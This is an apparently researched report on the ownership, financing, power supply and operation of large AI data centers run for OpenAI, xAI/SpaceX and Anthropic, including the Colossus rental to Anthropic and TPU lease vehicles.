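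The $500 million also made OpenAI a part-owner of its landlord, though probably a minor one. SB Energy was reportedly seeking a stock market valuation of up to $50 billion in 2026, according to Deutscher. At $50 billion, a $500 million stake would be 1 percent of the company. OpenAI may own more than that, since it invested earlier.

OpenAI's second agreement with SB Energy is much larger. In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus at and around a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, calls it OpenAI's first directly leased campus. Oracle is the tenant at Abilene, but here OpenAI is the tenant and pays the rent itself, and only as each part of the capacity becomes available.

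Reports give the size of the campus as either 8 or 10 GW, but the two figures measure different things. OpenAI leased approximately 8 GW of IT power, according to OpenAI (2026). The 10 GW is the new generating capacity planned to support the campus, including 9.2 GW from natural gas, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026). The figures are consistent, since 8 GW of computing equipment would need 9.6 to 11.2 GW if cooling and other losses add 20 to 40 percent, the range Epoch AI assumes for most sites. The lease is best described as 8 GW, almost ten times the IT power at Abilene.

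The campus might reach 8 GW by 2032, but very little of that is certain yet, and the permit applications so far cover a much smaller project. The first 800 MW should become available in 2028, largely over existing power lines. OpenAI says the rest depends on new infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. The first gas plant in the permit process would generate about 2 GW, and its developer plans to start building it in early 2027. The project's federal permitting dashboard lists only two data center buildings on about 1,300 acres. In July, according to local reporting cited by Data Center Frontier, Ohio's environmental regulator found one water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information.

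Ownership and control are divided differently at Pike County than at Abilene. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center. The US Department of Energy, which ran the old enrichment plant, controls part of the land, but nothing in the published terms gives it a say in what OpenAI computes there. OpenAI could make this arrangement without Oracle partly because Nvidia is guaranteeing part of the lease and power costs, which gives SB Energy the kind of financial backing that lenders had wanted from Oracle.

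The important unknown is who will own the chips. Nvidia will be the only supplier of computing equipment, but the companies have not named an owner. Lilly mentions reports that Nvidia and OpenAI are discussing how to finance chip purchases worth up to $350 billion over the life of the project, which would make sense if OpenAI, or a financing vehicle set up for it, were going to own the chips. OpenAI could then run its own machines in SB Energy's buildings with no cloud company involved, or hire Oracle or a neocloud to run them. Either way, SB Energy, as landlord, would learn little about the computing work beyond how much power it used.

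### Project Camellia

OpenAI comes closer to full ownership in Effingham County, Georgia, about 45 minutes northwest of Savannah. In July 2026 it announced Project Camellia, a data center there that it says it is "designing and developing" itself. eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center as AI Infrastructure Spending Surges* (2026) describes it as the first site where OpenAI leads both design and development. OpenAI plans four buildings on about 1,400 acres, opening in phases from 2028.

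OpenAI has usually left property ownership to others. In July, however, its affiliate Octans GA LLC bought about 1,440 acres for $773.6 million, according to records reported in the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI paid $773M for Effingham land, records show* (2026). The seller was Effingham County's industrial development authority, a public body that had bought a much larger tract, including this land, for about $31 million in 2006. The authority received about $346.5 million of the sale price, and another $406 million went to, or was spent on behalf of, a private company involved in developing the industrial park. The purchase price was about 17 times OpenAI's total capital spending in the first quarter of the year.

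The affiliate could still lose the land. In October, opponents who have sued the development authority asked a judge to void the sale without a trial, alleging that the authority broke open meetings and public records laws (Effingham Herald, *OpenAI Data Center Plaintiffs Ask Judge to Void Land Deal*, 2026). In November the county commissioners unanimously approved the site plan and put off a decision on a data center moratorium until January, but OpenAI needs further approvals before it can start construction (Effingham Herald, *Effingham Approves OpenAI Site Plan, Tables Moratorium*, 2026).

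OpenAI does not control the power supply to its Georgia data center. CBS News reports in *OpenAI is bringing a massive AI data center to Georgia* that Georgia Power will supply 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032, under a 25-year agreement that lets the utility reduce deliveries when demand is high. Because the 3.2 GW also has to cover cooling and power losses, it would support roughly 2.3 to 2.7 GW of IT power on Epoch AI's assumptions, about three times as much as Abilene.

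The other layers are still undecided. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) lists design, financing and "operating model" among the work that remains, and mentions "our infrastructure and financing partners" without naming any. w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had yet to choose a finance and development partner, but also that OpenAI was developing the project itself. Both statements can be true if OpenAI leads the early planning and brings in another company to build.

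The choice of partner will probably decide how much of Camellia OpenAI controls. County leaders valued the project at $20 billion, but Katti told Bloomberg that it would cost more than $30 billion at full size, w.media reports. OpenAI is unlikely to pay that from its own funds, because it had spent little on capital investment before it bought the land. An outside investor might lend against the campus and leave OpenAI as its owner, or might insist on owning the buildings and leasing them to OpenAI. In Milam County, OpenAI also wanted to build for itself at first, but became a customer with control over the design. It has a stronger bargaining position in Georgia because it already owns the site while it negotiates over the buildings.

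Even Camellia's connection to Stargate is uncertain. w.media places the project within the Stargate program, while Spiess reports in *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center Development Near Savannah, Georgia* that it is not. OpenAI did not use the name Stargate when it announced either the Georgia or the Ohio campus. The disagreement makes no practical difference if Stargate is only a brand, but it would matter a great deal if the joint venture had ever owned the program's sites.

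### "The campuses we own and operate"

On November 5, 2026, two days after voters approved dozens of measures to limit data centers, OpenAI promised to pay its full power costs, publish construction plans in advance and use less electricity when the grid is under strain. OpenAI made these commitments for "the campuses we own and operate", according to the press release quoted by Shapero. Read literally, that phrase covers no existing data center.

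Other companies own the buildings and chips at Abilene. Oracle or SoftBank would own the chips at the other six sites on Epoch AI's list, and SB Energy will own and operate the Pike County campus. The remaining site is Camellia, where an OpenAI affiliate owns the land. It has no buildings yet, and OpenAI has not decided who will operate the campus.

The phrase is more accurate if it refers to the future. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) describes the promise as applying to future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates. OpenAI may well mean Camellia, and possibly projects it has not announced. But it wrote of "our Stargate campuses" in January 2026 and called Abilene "our first campus" in July, so readers of those statements could reasonably think that the November promises covered Abilene too.

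News coverage has tended to drop the qualification. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, describes the promises as applying to OpenAI's data centers in general. The difference matters to residents near most Stargate sites, because a promise limited to campuses OpenAI owns and operates would not bind the developers there, which are companies such as Vantage, STACK Infrastructure and Related Digital. OpenAI can still make similar promises at sites that other companies own, as it has in Ohio, where it plans a public agreement with the local community. It also wants lawmakers to make some of its commitments mandatory across the industry, which would bind the owners of the buildings it uses today.

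## Who owns and runs xAI's Colossus, and who uses it?

Colossus is a group of data centers in and around Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI set up to train Grok. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026. It told investors "We own and operate" these clusters in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the prospectus for its stock market listing. SpaceX has far better reason to say this than OpenAI has to use almost the same words about its campuses, since OpenAI's phrase fits no working data center. No hyperscaler appears among the owners or operators of Colossus.

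Even at Colossus, other companies have owned or controlled some parts. xAI rented its first building for nearly two years and much of its generating equipment for longer, and it appears to lease computing hardware from a firm run by a SpaceX director. Since mid-2026 it has also let a competitor, Anthropic, choose what runs on a large part of its machines. Anthropic now uses all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2.

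### From appliance factory to gigawatt cluster

Colossus 1 occupies a 785,000-square-foot former Electrolux appliance factory. xAI has run it as a data center since June 2024, according to CoStar News' *Musk's rocket firm buys Memphis data center for AI projects* (2026). Satellite images show work starting in April 2024 with a new road on the site. The building held computing power equal to 25,000 H100 chips by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

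SpaceX says the first cluster took 122 days, against about two years for a typical 100 MW data center on an empty site. The comparison favors Colossus because xAI started with a finished shell and brought in mobile gas generators. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* explains that xAI used the generators because utilities had told Musk's team a grid connection would take years. The site reached its present size in July 2025, when xAI added about 30,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips.

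xAI acquired the site for Colossus 2 in March 2025, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*. The first building, which the company calls Macrohard, has about a million square feet and stands in the Whitehaven district of Memphis. The expansion then moved toward Southaven, just over the state line in Mississippi. Macrohardrr is a former logistics warehouse there, and Minihard is going up near the border. Gun Range takes its name from a police and fire training ground, and Spam from a warehouse that stored the canned meat. Musk expected Gun Range to start by the end of November 2026, for training, and Spam in December, for inference.

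The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, with the Colossus 2 figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

| Date | Colossus 1, IT power | Colossus 1, H100-equivalents | Colossus 2, IT power | Colossus 2, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 139 MW | 100,000 | – | – |
| February 2025 | 278 MW | 200,000 | – | – |
| July 2025 | 340 MW | 276,000 | – | – |
| October 2025 | 268 MW | 209,000 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
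| April 2026 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 340 MW | 276,000 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| February 2027 (projected) | 340 MW | 276,000 | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

The dip at Colossus 1 in autumn 2025 happened while xAI was replacing the cooling equipment. In June 2026 the two sites together had about 1.29 GW of IT power and 1.39 million H100-equivalents.

The June figure for Colossus 2 depends partly on SpaceX's own forecast. SpaceX told investors that the next phase would add at least 220,000 chips, and Epoch AI accepted that they had been added by mid-June because the cooling equipment and turbines on site could support them. The estimate had not changed by early November, according to the Russian trade report *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска уже опередил Stargate* (2026). A month later, it was still unclear how much of the Memphis capacity was running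 and how much was waiting for power, according to *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026).

Musk's figures for Colossus 2 have exceeded the evidence before. When he spoke of starting 1 GW there, satellite images showed enough cooling for only about 350 MW, ServerNews reports. He forecasts about 1.2 million chips across the Colossus 2 buildings at the end of 2026. The first cluster there had 110,000 chips and used about 210 MW, or 1.9 kW per chip. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would need about 2.3 GW before cooling, well above the 1.5 GW that Epoch AI projects for February 2027.

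### Who holds each layer

Phoenix Investors, a Milwaukee firm that buys and renovates industrial property, owned the Colossus 1 building until an affiliate of SpaceX bought it for $185 million. CoStar News reported the sale on May 26, 2026, almost three weeks after Anthropic announced that it would take over the whole cluster inside. The price was about 1.4 percent of the $12.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates the data center cost. The purchase removed the risk that a landlord with a small stake in the site's value could go to court to evict a tenant with billions of dollars of equipment in the building.

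Power has involved more outside companies than any other layer. Cleanview estimates that Colossus 1 gets about 300 MW from the grid and that 12 on-site gas turbines can add about 198 MW. Colossus 2 had no grid supply for its first year. Its electricity came from gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, at a former Duke Energy power station that xAI bought in 2025. In May 2026 Cleanview counted about 59 turbines there, with a combined capacity of 1.3 GW.

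xAI rented many of these turbines. Its main supplier, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, had committed about 1,140 MW to xAI, two-thirds of its order book. SpaceX has since moved toward buying. In the first quarter of 2026 it signed contracts for $925 million of turbines, and on April 30 it agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. The batteries that smooth the supply come from Tesla, Musk's car company.

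SpaceXAI now relies more on the grid, though. In May 2026, when civil rights and environmental groups asked a court to shut the turbines down over missing permits, the company replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. By December 1, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, had connected Colossus 2 to its grid. Skidmore reports that Musk put the additional supply at almost a gigawatt, but TVA did not confirm the figure. SpaceX also has approval for a permanent 1.2 GW gas plant at Southaven. Once it is running, Colossus 2 will have two large sources of power, and the company will control only the gas plant.

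It is not certain who owns the chips. Epoch AI names SpaceXAI as their owner at both sites, and SpaceX told investors that it has "full ownership of training infrastructure". But a commentary on the news site SpaceWar describes a "Valor compute lease" that involves payments of about $20.2 billion to a firm run by Antonio Gracias, a member of SpaceX's board. If the lease covers chips at Colossus, Gracias's firm, or an investment vehicle it manages, probably owns them.

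The lease could cover a large part of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites cost $48.7 billion in total, including the buildings. But lease payments include the lessor's financing costs and profit, so the chips would be worth less than $20.2 billion. Gracias would help govern the company that owed his firm the money, so the firm would be a weaker outside check than an ordinary lender.

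xAI's own staff have operated the first site from the beginning. SpaceX acquired the parent company, X.AI Holdings, on February 2, 2026, and xAI became SpaceXAI, although some reports from November already use a newer name, SpaceXSI. Musk controlled both companies before the merger, so it did not bring in a new person at the top. It did bring in a parent with far more money.

SpaceX needed that money because its AI business was spending far more than it earned. In the first quarter of 2026 the business, which includes the social network X, had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of about $2.5 billion. SpaceX's main source of profit is its satellite internet service, Starlink, whose segment earned $1.2 billion that quarter, less than half of what the AI business lost. Capital spending on AI was $7.7 billion, more than three times the spending on rockets and satellites combined. In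 June SpaceX raised about $75 billion in its stock market listing, after telling investors that some of the proceeds would pay for more AI computing.

The table shows how the layers have changed hands.

| Layer | Colossus 1, until spring 2026 | Colossus 1, late 2026 | Colossus 2, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Phoenix Investors | SpaceX affiliate | SpaceXAI |
| Power | Grid and on-site turbines | Grid and on-site turbines | Turbines at Southaven, plus TVA's grid from about December |
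| Chips | xAI, some perhaps leased | SpaceXAI, some perhaps leased | SpaceXAI, some perhaps leased |
| Daily operation | xAI | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI |
| Choice of workload | xAI | Anthropic | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, each for its own share |

### Anthropic moves in

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of the capacity at Colossus 1, which it described as more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic gave no price, but SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity came online. The contracts covered about 325,000 chips at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, along with ordinary processors, storage and networking. Anthropic keeps the rights to its models and data.

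About 105,000 of the chips Anthropic rented must be at Colossus 2. If they are like the other chips there, they equal about 265,000 H100s. Anthropic would then have rented roughly 540,000 H100-equivalents in total, nearly 40 percent of the computing power at the two sites in June. The price works out at about $3,850 per chip per month, or a little over $5 an hour.

The companies enlarged the deal within months. By late September, Anthropic's draft filing put the maximum at $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters report relayed in IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus, published on October 26, put it at $120.5 billion over terms extending into 2029. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year,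 up from the original rate of $15 billion that Epoch AI cited for Colossus.

The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and calculated that the June terms would have come to between $43.75 billion and $46.25 billion, so the maximum more than doubled in under five months. Anthropic may pay much less than $120.5 billion, since either company can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods end in early 2027.

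A single "Customer B" accounted for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter, or about $1.7 billion a month. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified the customer as Anthropic. The monthly figure falls between the June and October rates, which fits a contract under which SpaceXAI was still adding capacity.

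It is harder to tell what the larger sum buys. At the June price per chip, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 800,000 chips, but Epoch AI's figures for June imply only about 670,000 across both sites. Anthropic is probably paying more per chip for newer hardware, taking space in the Southaven buildings that Musk expected to open around the time of the final delivery, or both. If it is taking that space, SpaceXAI is building part of Colossus for a competitor.

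Other companies also rent computing from SpaceX. In April 2026 it agreed to supply Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, and obtained an option to buy the company at a $60 billion valuation. The two have since signed a merger agreement. Reflection AI, a smaller AI developer, agreed in June to pay $150 million a month through 2029, or $6.3 billion in all (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). ServerNews also lists Google, a hyperscaler that normally rents computing to AI labs, among the companies with large rental agreements.

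### Why rent a cluster to a rival?

SpaceX presented the Anthropic contracts as a way to earn money from spare capacity. It told investors that it had enough computing power for its own models and its customers, and that it could take capacity back for internal projects if needed. Anthropic announced the deal two weeks before SpaceX's public filing of May 20, so SpaceX could also show investors a large new source of revenue.

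There was also a technical reason, according to Bloomberg. SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays in the connections between Colossus 1 and its other data centers (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Colossus 1 contains three types of Nvidia chip (H100, H200 and B200). In a large training run, the chips must constantly exchange results, so slower chips and slow connections hold up the faster ones. A customer using only Colossus 1 doesn't have to connect it to the other sites, and could use the older chips for inference, which runs many smaller jobs side by side. SpaceXAI was meanwhile training its next large model, Grok-5, at Colossus 2.

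The technical account explains why SpaceXAI gave up Colossus 1, but not why it also rented out newer chips at Colossus 2. The more general explanation is that Anthropic had customers for the computing and SpaceXAI had too few. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion at the end of July 2026. SpaceX's AI business, including X, had annualized revenue of about $3.3 billion in the first quarter. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic alone would pay SpaceX more than four times that rate.

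In February Musk accused Claude on X of hating several groups of people and called this "misanthropic and evil". Three months later his company agreed to supply the machines that Claude runs on. SpaceX's lawyers told the US securities regulator in June that if the Anthropic contracts ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", because frontier computing was scarce. SpaceX had an interest in saying so, since it was arguing that its business did not depend on Anthropic and so it did not need to publish the contracts. But the other rental deals suggest there was plenty of demand.

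### When a lab becomes the landlord

Anthropic uses Colossus 1 as a dedicated cloud cluster, with SpaceXAI in the role a hyperscaler would usually fill. The site is still self-directed, but no longer by the lab that built it. Colossus 2 is now closer to a shared cloud, since it has several customers and its owner also uses it.

Anthropic was already renting computing from a competitor, Google, which develops the Gemini models. SpaceXAI differs mainly in having little other computing to fall back on. Nearly all of its computing is in the Memphis area, while Google has many data centers around the world. If Grok became much more popular, or if SpaceXAI decided to train a far larger model, it would want back the chips it has rented out.

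SpaceX also depends on Anthropic, which now provides about a third of its revenue. SpaceX would lose a great deal of money if it removed Anthropic without a replacement tenant ready. This gives Anthropic some commercial protection while the contracts run, but it doesn't stop SpaceXAI's staff from learning about a rival's operations.

The rental has opposite effects on the risk from insiders at the two labs. Suppose a small group at SpaceXAI wanted as much computing as possible for a private project. It could not use the chips that Anthropic rents without taking them back, which Anthropic would notice at once. Anthropic therefore has a partial view of how SpaceXAI uses Colossus, which no outside company had when xAI was the only user.

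The group would still have a lot of computing capacity. In June SpaceXAI kept roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents outside the Anthropic contracts, about three times the capacity of Colossus 1, though Cursor used some of them. SpaceXAI's staff can use those machines without going through an outside cloud company. The October enlargement may have cut this share considerably, but SpaceX is adding buildings that increase it.

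If insiders at Anthropic misused a model at Colossus, SpaceXAI might be quicker than Amazon to report suspicious activity, because it would gain from a competitor's scandal. But SpaceXAI would also have more reason to look for trade secrets, so Anthropic has a strong motive to reveal as little as possible to it. That secrecy would also make it harder for SpaceXAI to notice insider misuse.

### The next campuses

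SpaceX is planning much larger sites outside Tennessee. Musk has named a proposed campus in Cochise County, Arizona, Colossus 3, according to KJZZ's *Planned mega data center in Cochise County revealed as SpaceX's Colossus 3* (2026). SpaceX has asked the local power cooperative for 6 GW and would run the campus on gas turbines until the cooperative could supply it. The county's planning commissioners were due to vote on the application on December 9, 2026. If they approve it, the project won't need a vote from the county supervisors unless the supervisors appeal. Arizona's utility regulator must still approve the electricity agreements, and several state agencies must review other parts of the plan.

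SpaceX would thus repeat the Memphis approach at Colossus 3, generating its own power first and relying on a utility later. Each approval gives an outside body some influence over whether SpaceX can build, but none of the reviews covers who would use the machines or for what.

A second project, in Starbase, Texas, would face fewer local obstacles because SpaceX owns most of the town's land and employs most of its residents. The town, which surrounds SpaceX's rocket site, has announced a public hearing on a gas-fired power plant and computing campus with an initial cost of $24 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a s $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer*. SpaceX would apparently own the campus. The state could still oppose the project, because the incoming governor campaigned against approving new data centers until Texas has stronger protections against their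 effects.

SpaceX probably doesn't intend to use all of this capacity for Grok. Before its listing, it told investors that it expected to sign more contracts like Anthropic's. It expects revenue of $300 billion to $500 billion from AI computing infrastructure once it has 10 GW running, IT之家 reports. That is at least 90 times the revenue of its entire AI business in 2025.

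## Which data centers are Anthropic's own?

On November 12, 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, starting with data centers built with Fluidstack in Texas and New York. More sites would follow, all "custom built for Anthropic". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called it the first major build-out the company had taken on directly, without a cloud partner such as Amazon or Google. Fluidstack (2025) wrote, more accurately, that Anthropic had selected it to deliver the sites. So far, Anthropic is not publicly known to own the land, the building or the chips at any of them.

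According to its prospectus, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by June 30 it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Other companies raised most of the money for the original program. Lenders have committed nearly $50 billion to it, about $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Anthropic is not one of the borrowers, but it has promised to pay rent for long enough to repay the debt.

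Anthropic nevertheless tells investors that it is increasingly building its own infrastructure. By this it means moving from a cloud-only model toward dedicated data centers and chips that it leases directly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The plan is called Anthropic Direct. Outside companies provide the real estate and power and operate the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a Fortune report. newmoney's *Anthropic*, a Greek retelling of a Financial Times investigation, puts the program at about a dozen large data centers in North America, built to Anthropic's specifications. These sites are Anthropic's own in the sense that it specifies and uses them.

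### Lake Mariner, New York

Lake Mariner, at the site of a retired coal power plant beside Lake Ontario, is the first Fluidstack site known to have machines running for Anthropic. TeraWulf's companies lease the land. Project companies set up by TeraWulf own the buildings and borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent interest to build them.

Fluidstack rents the buildings for an initial ten years, with two five-year extension options. It starts paying rent on each building when TeraWulf hands it over, and the rent repays the lenders. Google's guarantee takes effect only when the lease on a building begins, so until then the lenders depend on TeraWulf's commitment to finish the work. If Fluidstack later stops paying, Google can keep the lease going or fund a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. It also benefits because the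 buildings use its tensor processing units (TPUs), chips it designs for AI work.

None of these companies appears to own the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026), they belong to the AI XPV Platform, a financing vehicle that leases them to Anthropic. Fluidstack seems to run them, since Epoch AI reports that Anthropic pays it for data center capacity and "deployment and operating services". Lockwood, an outside specialist in large computing systems, reads the arrangement the same way, but he puts a question mark after the statement that Fluidstack operates the chips, networks and storage. Anthropic chooses the workloads and had a say in the design.

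Even Anthropic's use of the site is an inference, though a good one. Epoch AI marks it "likely", based on Anthropic's announcement of a New York site and a trade report that Fluidstack would install TPUs at Lake Mariner. Elsewhere on the campus, TeraWulf mines bitcoin and leases two of the five AI buildings to Core42, a subsidiary of the Emirati technology company G42. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* (2026), a July profile of all five buildings, names Fluidstack as the owner and puts the running capacity at 100 MW. The August profile covers only the three Fluidstack buildings, names the financing vehicle as the chip owner and puts the running capacity at 42 MW.

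The 42 MW figure covers one building, which began operating around the end of May. A commissioned drone video showed some of its cooling units running on May 8. Epoch AI expected the second building by the end of October 2026 and the third by the end of March 2027, bringing the total to 378 MW. TeraWulf had promised the third for the last quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI considered optimistic. The amount of computing is much less certain than the power. Epoch AI's projection for the three buildings fell from about 974,000 H100-equivalents in July to 527,000 by late August, while its power projection did not change.

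### Four more Fluidstack sites

Epoch AI identifies five projects whose capacity Fluidstack will lease for Anthropic. The financing at each project follows the Lake Mariner pattern, though the terms of Google's support differ. The capacities in the table are IT power.

| Site | Developer | Capacity | Project debt | First capacity | Link to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | About May 2026 | Epoch AI rates it likely |
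| Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack and partners | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | Due second half of 2026 | Reported; Anthropic named only the state |
| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | No date found | Reported |
| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | Due second quarter of 2027 | Hut 8's agreement includes Anthropic |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | No date found | Reported |

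Fluidstack is becoming its own landlord at Abernathy. It formed a joint venture with TeraWulf in 2025 to build the campus, and took a 25-year lease with about $1.3 billion of credit support from Google. TeraWulf has since agreed to sell its 50.1 percent share for about $530 million to an investor group led by Fluidstack, Data Center Frontier reports. A landlord controlled by its tenant is unlikely to evict it, so the lenders are the outside party with the strongest claim on the building. Anthropic doesn't appear in the published accounts of the lease. The evidence for its link to Abernathy is the promise of a Texas site and Epoch AI's list.

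River Bend is the site most firmly linked to Anthropic. Hut 8, another company that came from bitcoin mining, develops the site, and Fluidstack "will operate high-performance compute clusters for Anthropic", according to Bitcoin Magazine. Fluidstack has a 15-year triple-net lease worth about $7 billion, under which the tenant normally pays taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. Google backs the rent and some operating obligations. The agreement also gives Hut 8 and Anthropic an option to develop up to 1,050 MW together elsewhere. That would make Anthropic more than a customer, though Hut 8 could still own the resulting sites.

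Less is public about Barber Lake and Meridian Arc. *Anthropic's S-1*, a profile by the investment platform Augment, reports that the financing vehicle's chips are for sites in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Meridian Arc is presumably the Indiana site. The chips in that first purchase amount to only about 1 GW, so they won't fill all five sites, which total 1,428 MW. The remaining space is probably for later deliveries.

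### Renting a building without Fluidstack

In June 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic planned to lease and manage data centers itself. According to a Reuters summary carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements totaling over 1 GW, and its executives had discussed having Google guarantee the rent. The 20-year Kentucky lease followed in July.

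TeraWulf had bought the Hawesville smelter in February, paying the seller $200 million in cash and a 6.8 percent interest in the subsidiary that would develop the site. It bought the site largely for its electrical connections. The smelter had drawn about 480 MW around the clock, and its transmission lines and a live substation were still there. Anthropic has options to extend its lease to 30 years. TeraWulf plans to deliver the 401 MW in phases, finishing by early 2028, and Anthropic starts paying rent on each phase on delivery. TeraWulf expects a backer with an investment-grade credit rating to support Anthropic's payments. Neither company has publicly named that backer.

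Anthropic leases the Kentucky site directly from the landlord rather than through a neocloud. At the Fluidstack sites, the lease would be at risk if Fluidstack failed, and Google could step in as tenant. The published terms of the Kentucky lease don't specify who will own the chips or run the cluster.

Another arrangement goes further, because the landlord was created to serve Anthropic. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, which will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic under long-term agreements. Funds managed by Macquarie, an Australian asset manager, will own the company together with GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves. They will provide "the majority of the equity" for each project. Macquarie did not name any sites or the other investors, who might include Anthropic with a small stake.

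Anthropic may also be moving into power generation. The Financial Times reported in November that the company had agreed to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators, but Reuters could not verify the report, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Generators would give Anthropic some of the control over its power supply that its landlords and their utilities otherwise hold.

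### Google's chips outside Google's cloud

Anthropic has long rented TPUs that Google owns and operates in its cloud. Under its leases with Broadcom, the chip company that produces TPUs with Google, Anthropic gets TPUs in buildings that Google does not run. The first of these leases is through the AI XPV Platform.

1. Investors led by funds that Apollo manages, with Blackstone and several banks, commit $34.5 billion to the vehicle.
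2. The vehicle buys racks of TPUs and owns them. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages, as the racks arrive.
3. Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and its payments cover the interest and repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the sale doesn't raise enough, Broadcom covers the shortfall on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion.

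The remaining $4.5 billion of debt has no such protection, and its holders are repaid last. They receive 8.5 percent interest, compared with 5.75 percent on the largest protected portion. For the higher rate, investors were willing to rely only on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips.

newmoney's account of the first lease matches Epoch AI's except for the name. It calls the vehicle Big Sky and reports that it agreed in June to buy about 875,000 TPUs, which Anthropic would lease for about $7.2 billion a year. After five years, Anthropic can buy them for $95. Even if that is the price per chip, the total would be about $83 million, compared with $36 billion in rent over the five years. The rent is slightly more than the vehicle borrowed, so the lease resembles buying the chips in installments. The vehicle holds title until about 2031, when Anthropic can become the owner, though the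 chips will be old by then.

The later leases are much larger. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement for "multiple gigawatts" of new TPU capacity starting in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that Broadcom put its part at 3.5 GW and told investors that Anthropic's use of it depended on the lab's continued commercial performance. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to arrange $63 billion for a second vehicle that will buy at least some of this equipment.

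Broadcom also backs the second vehicle, and UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes the formula. If Anthropic fails to pay, Broadcom covers the gap between 72.5 percent of the outstanding debt and whatever the equipment sells for. If $50 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose the other $13.75 billion. Andrew Giudici of KBRA considers TPUs harder to lease to a new customer than Nvidia's chips, because fewer companies use them. Lenders therefore need a guarantee more for TPUs than for Nvidia chips.

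Anthropic can also borrow part of the rent from Broadcom by issuing it up to $42 billion of notes, which Broadcom may later convert into Anthropic shares. The notes carry 9 percent interest, which is added to the debt instead of paid in cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. If Anthropic misses revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom can convert at a 15 percent discount to the market price. The full $42 billion would cover about a quarter of the rent.

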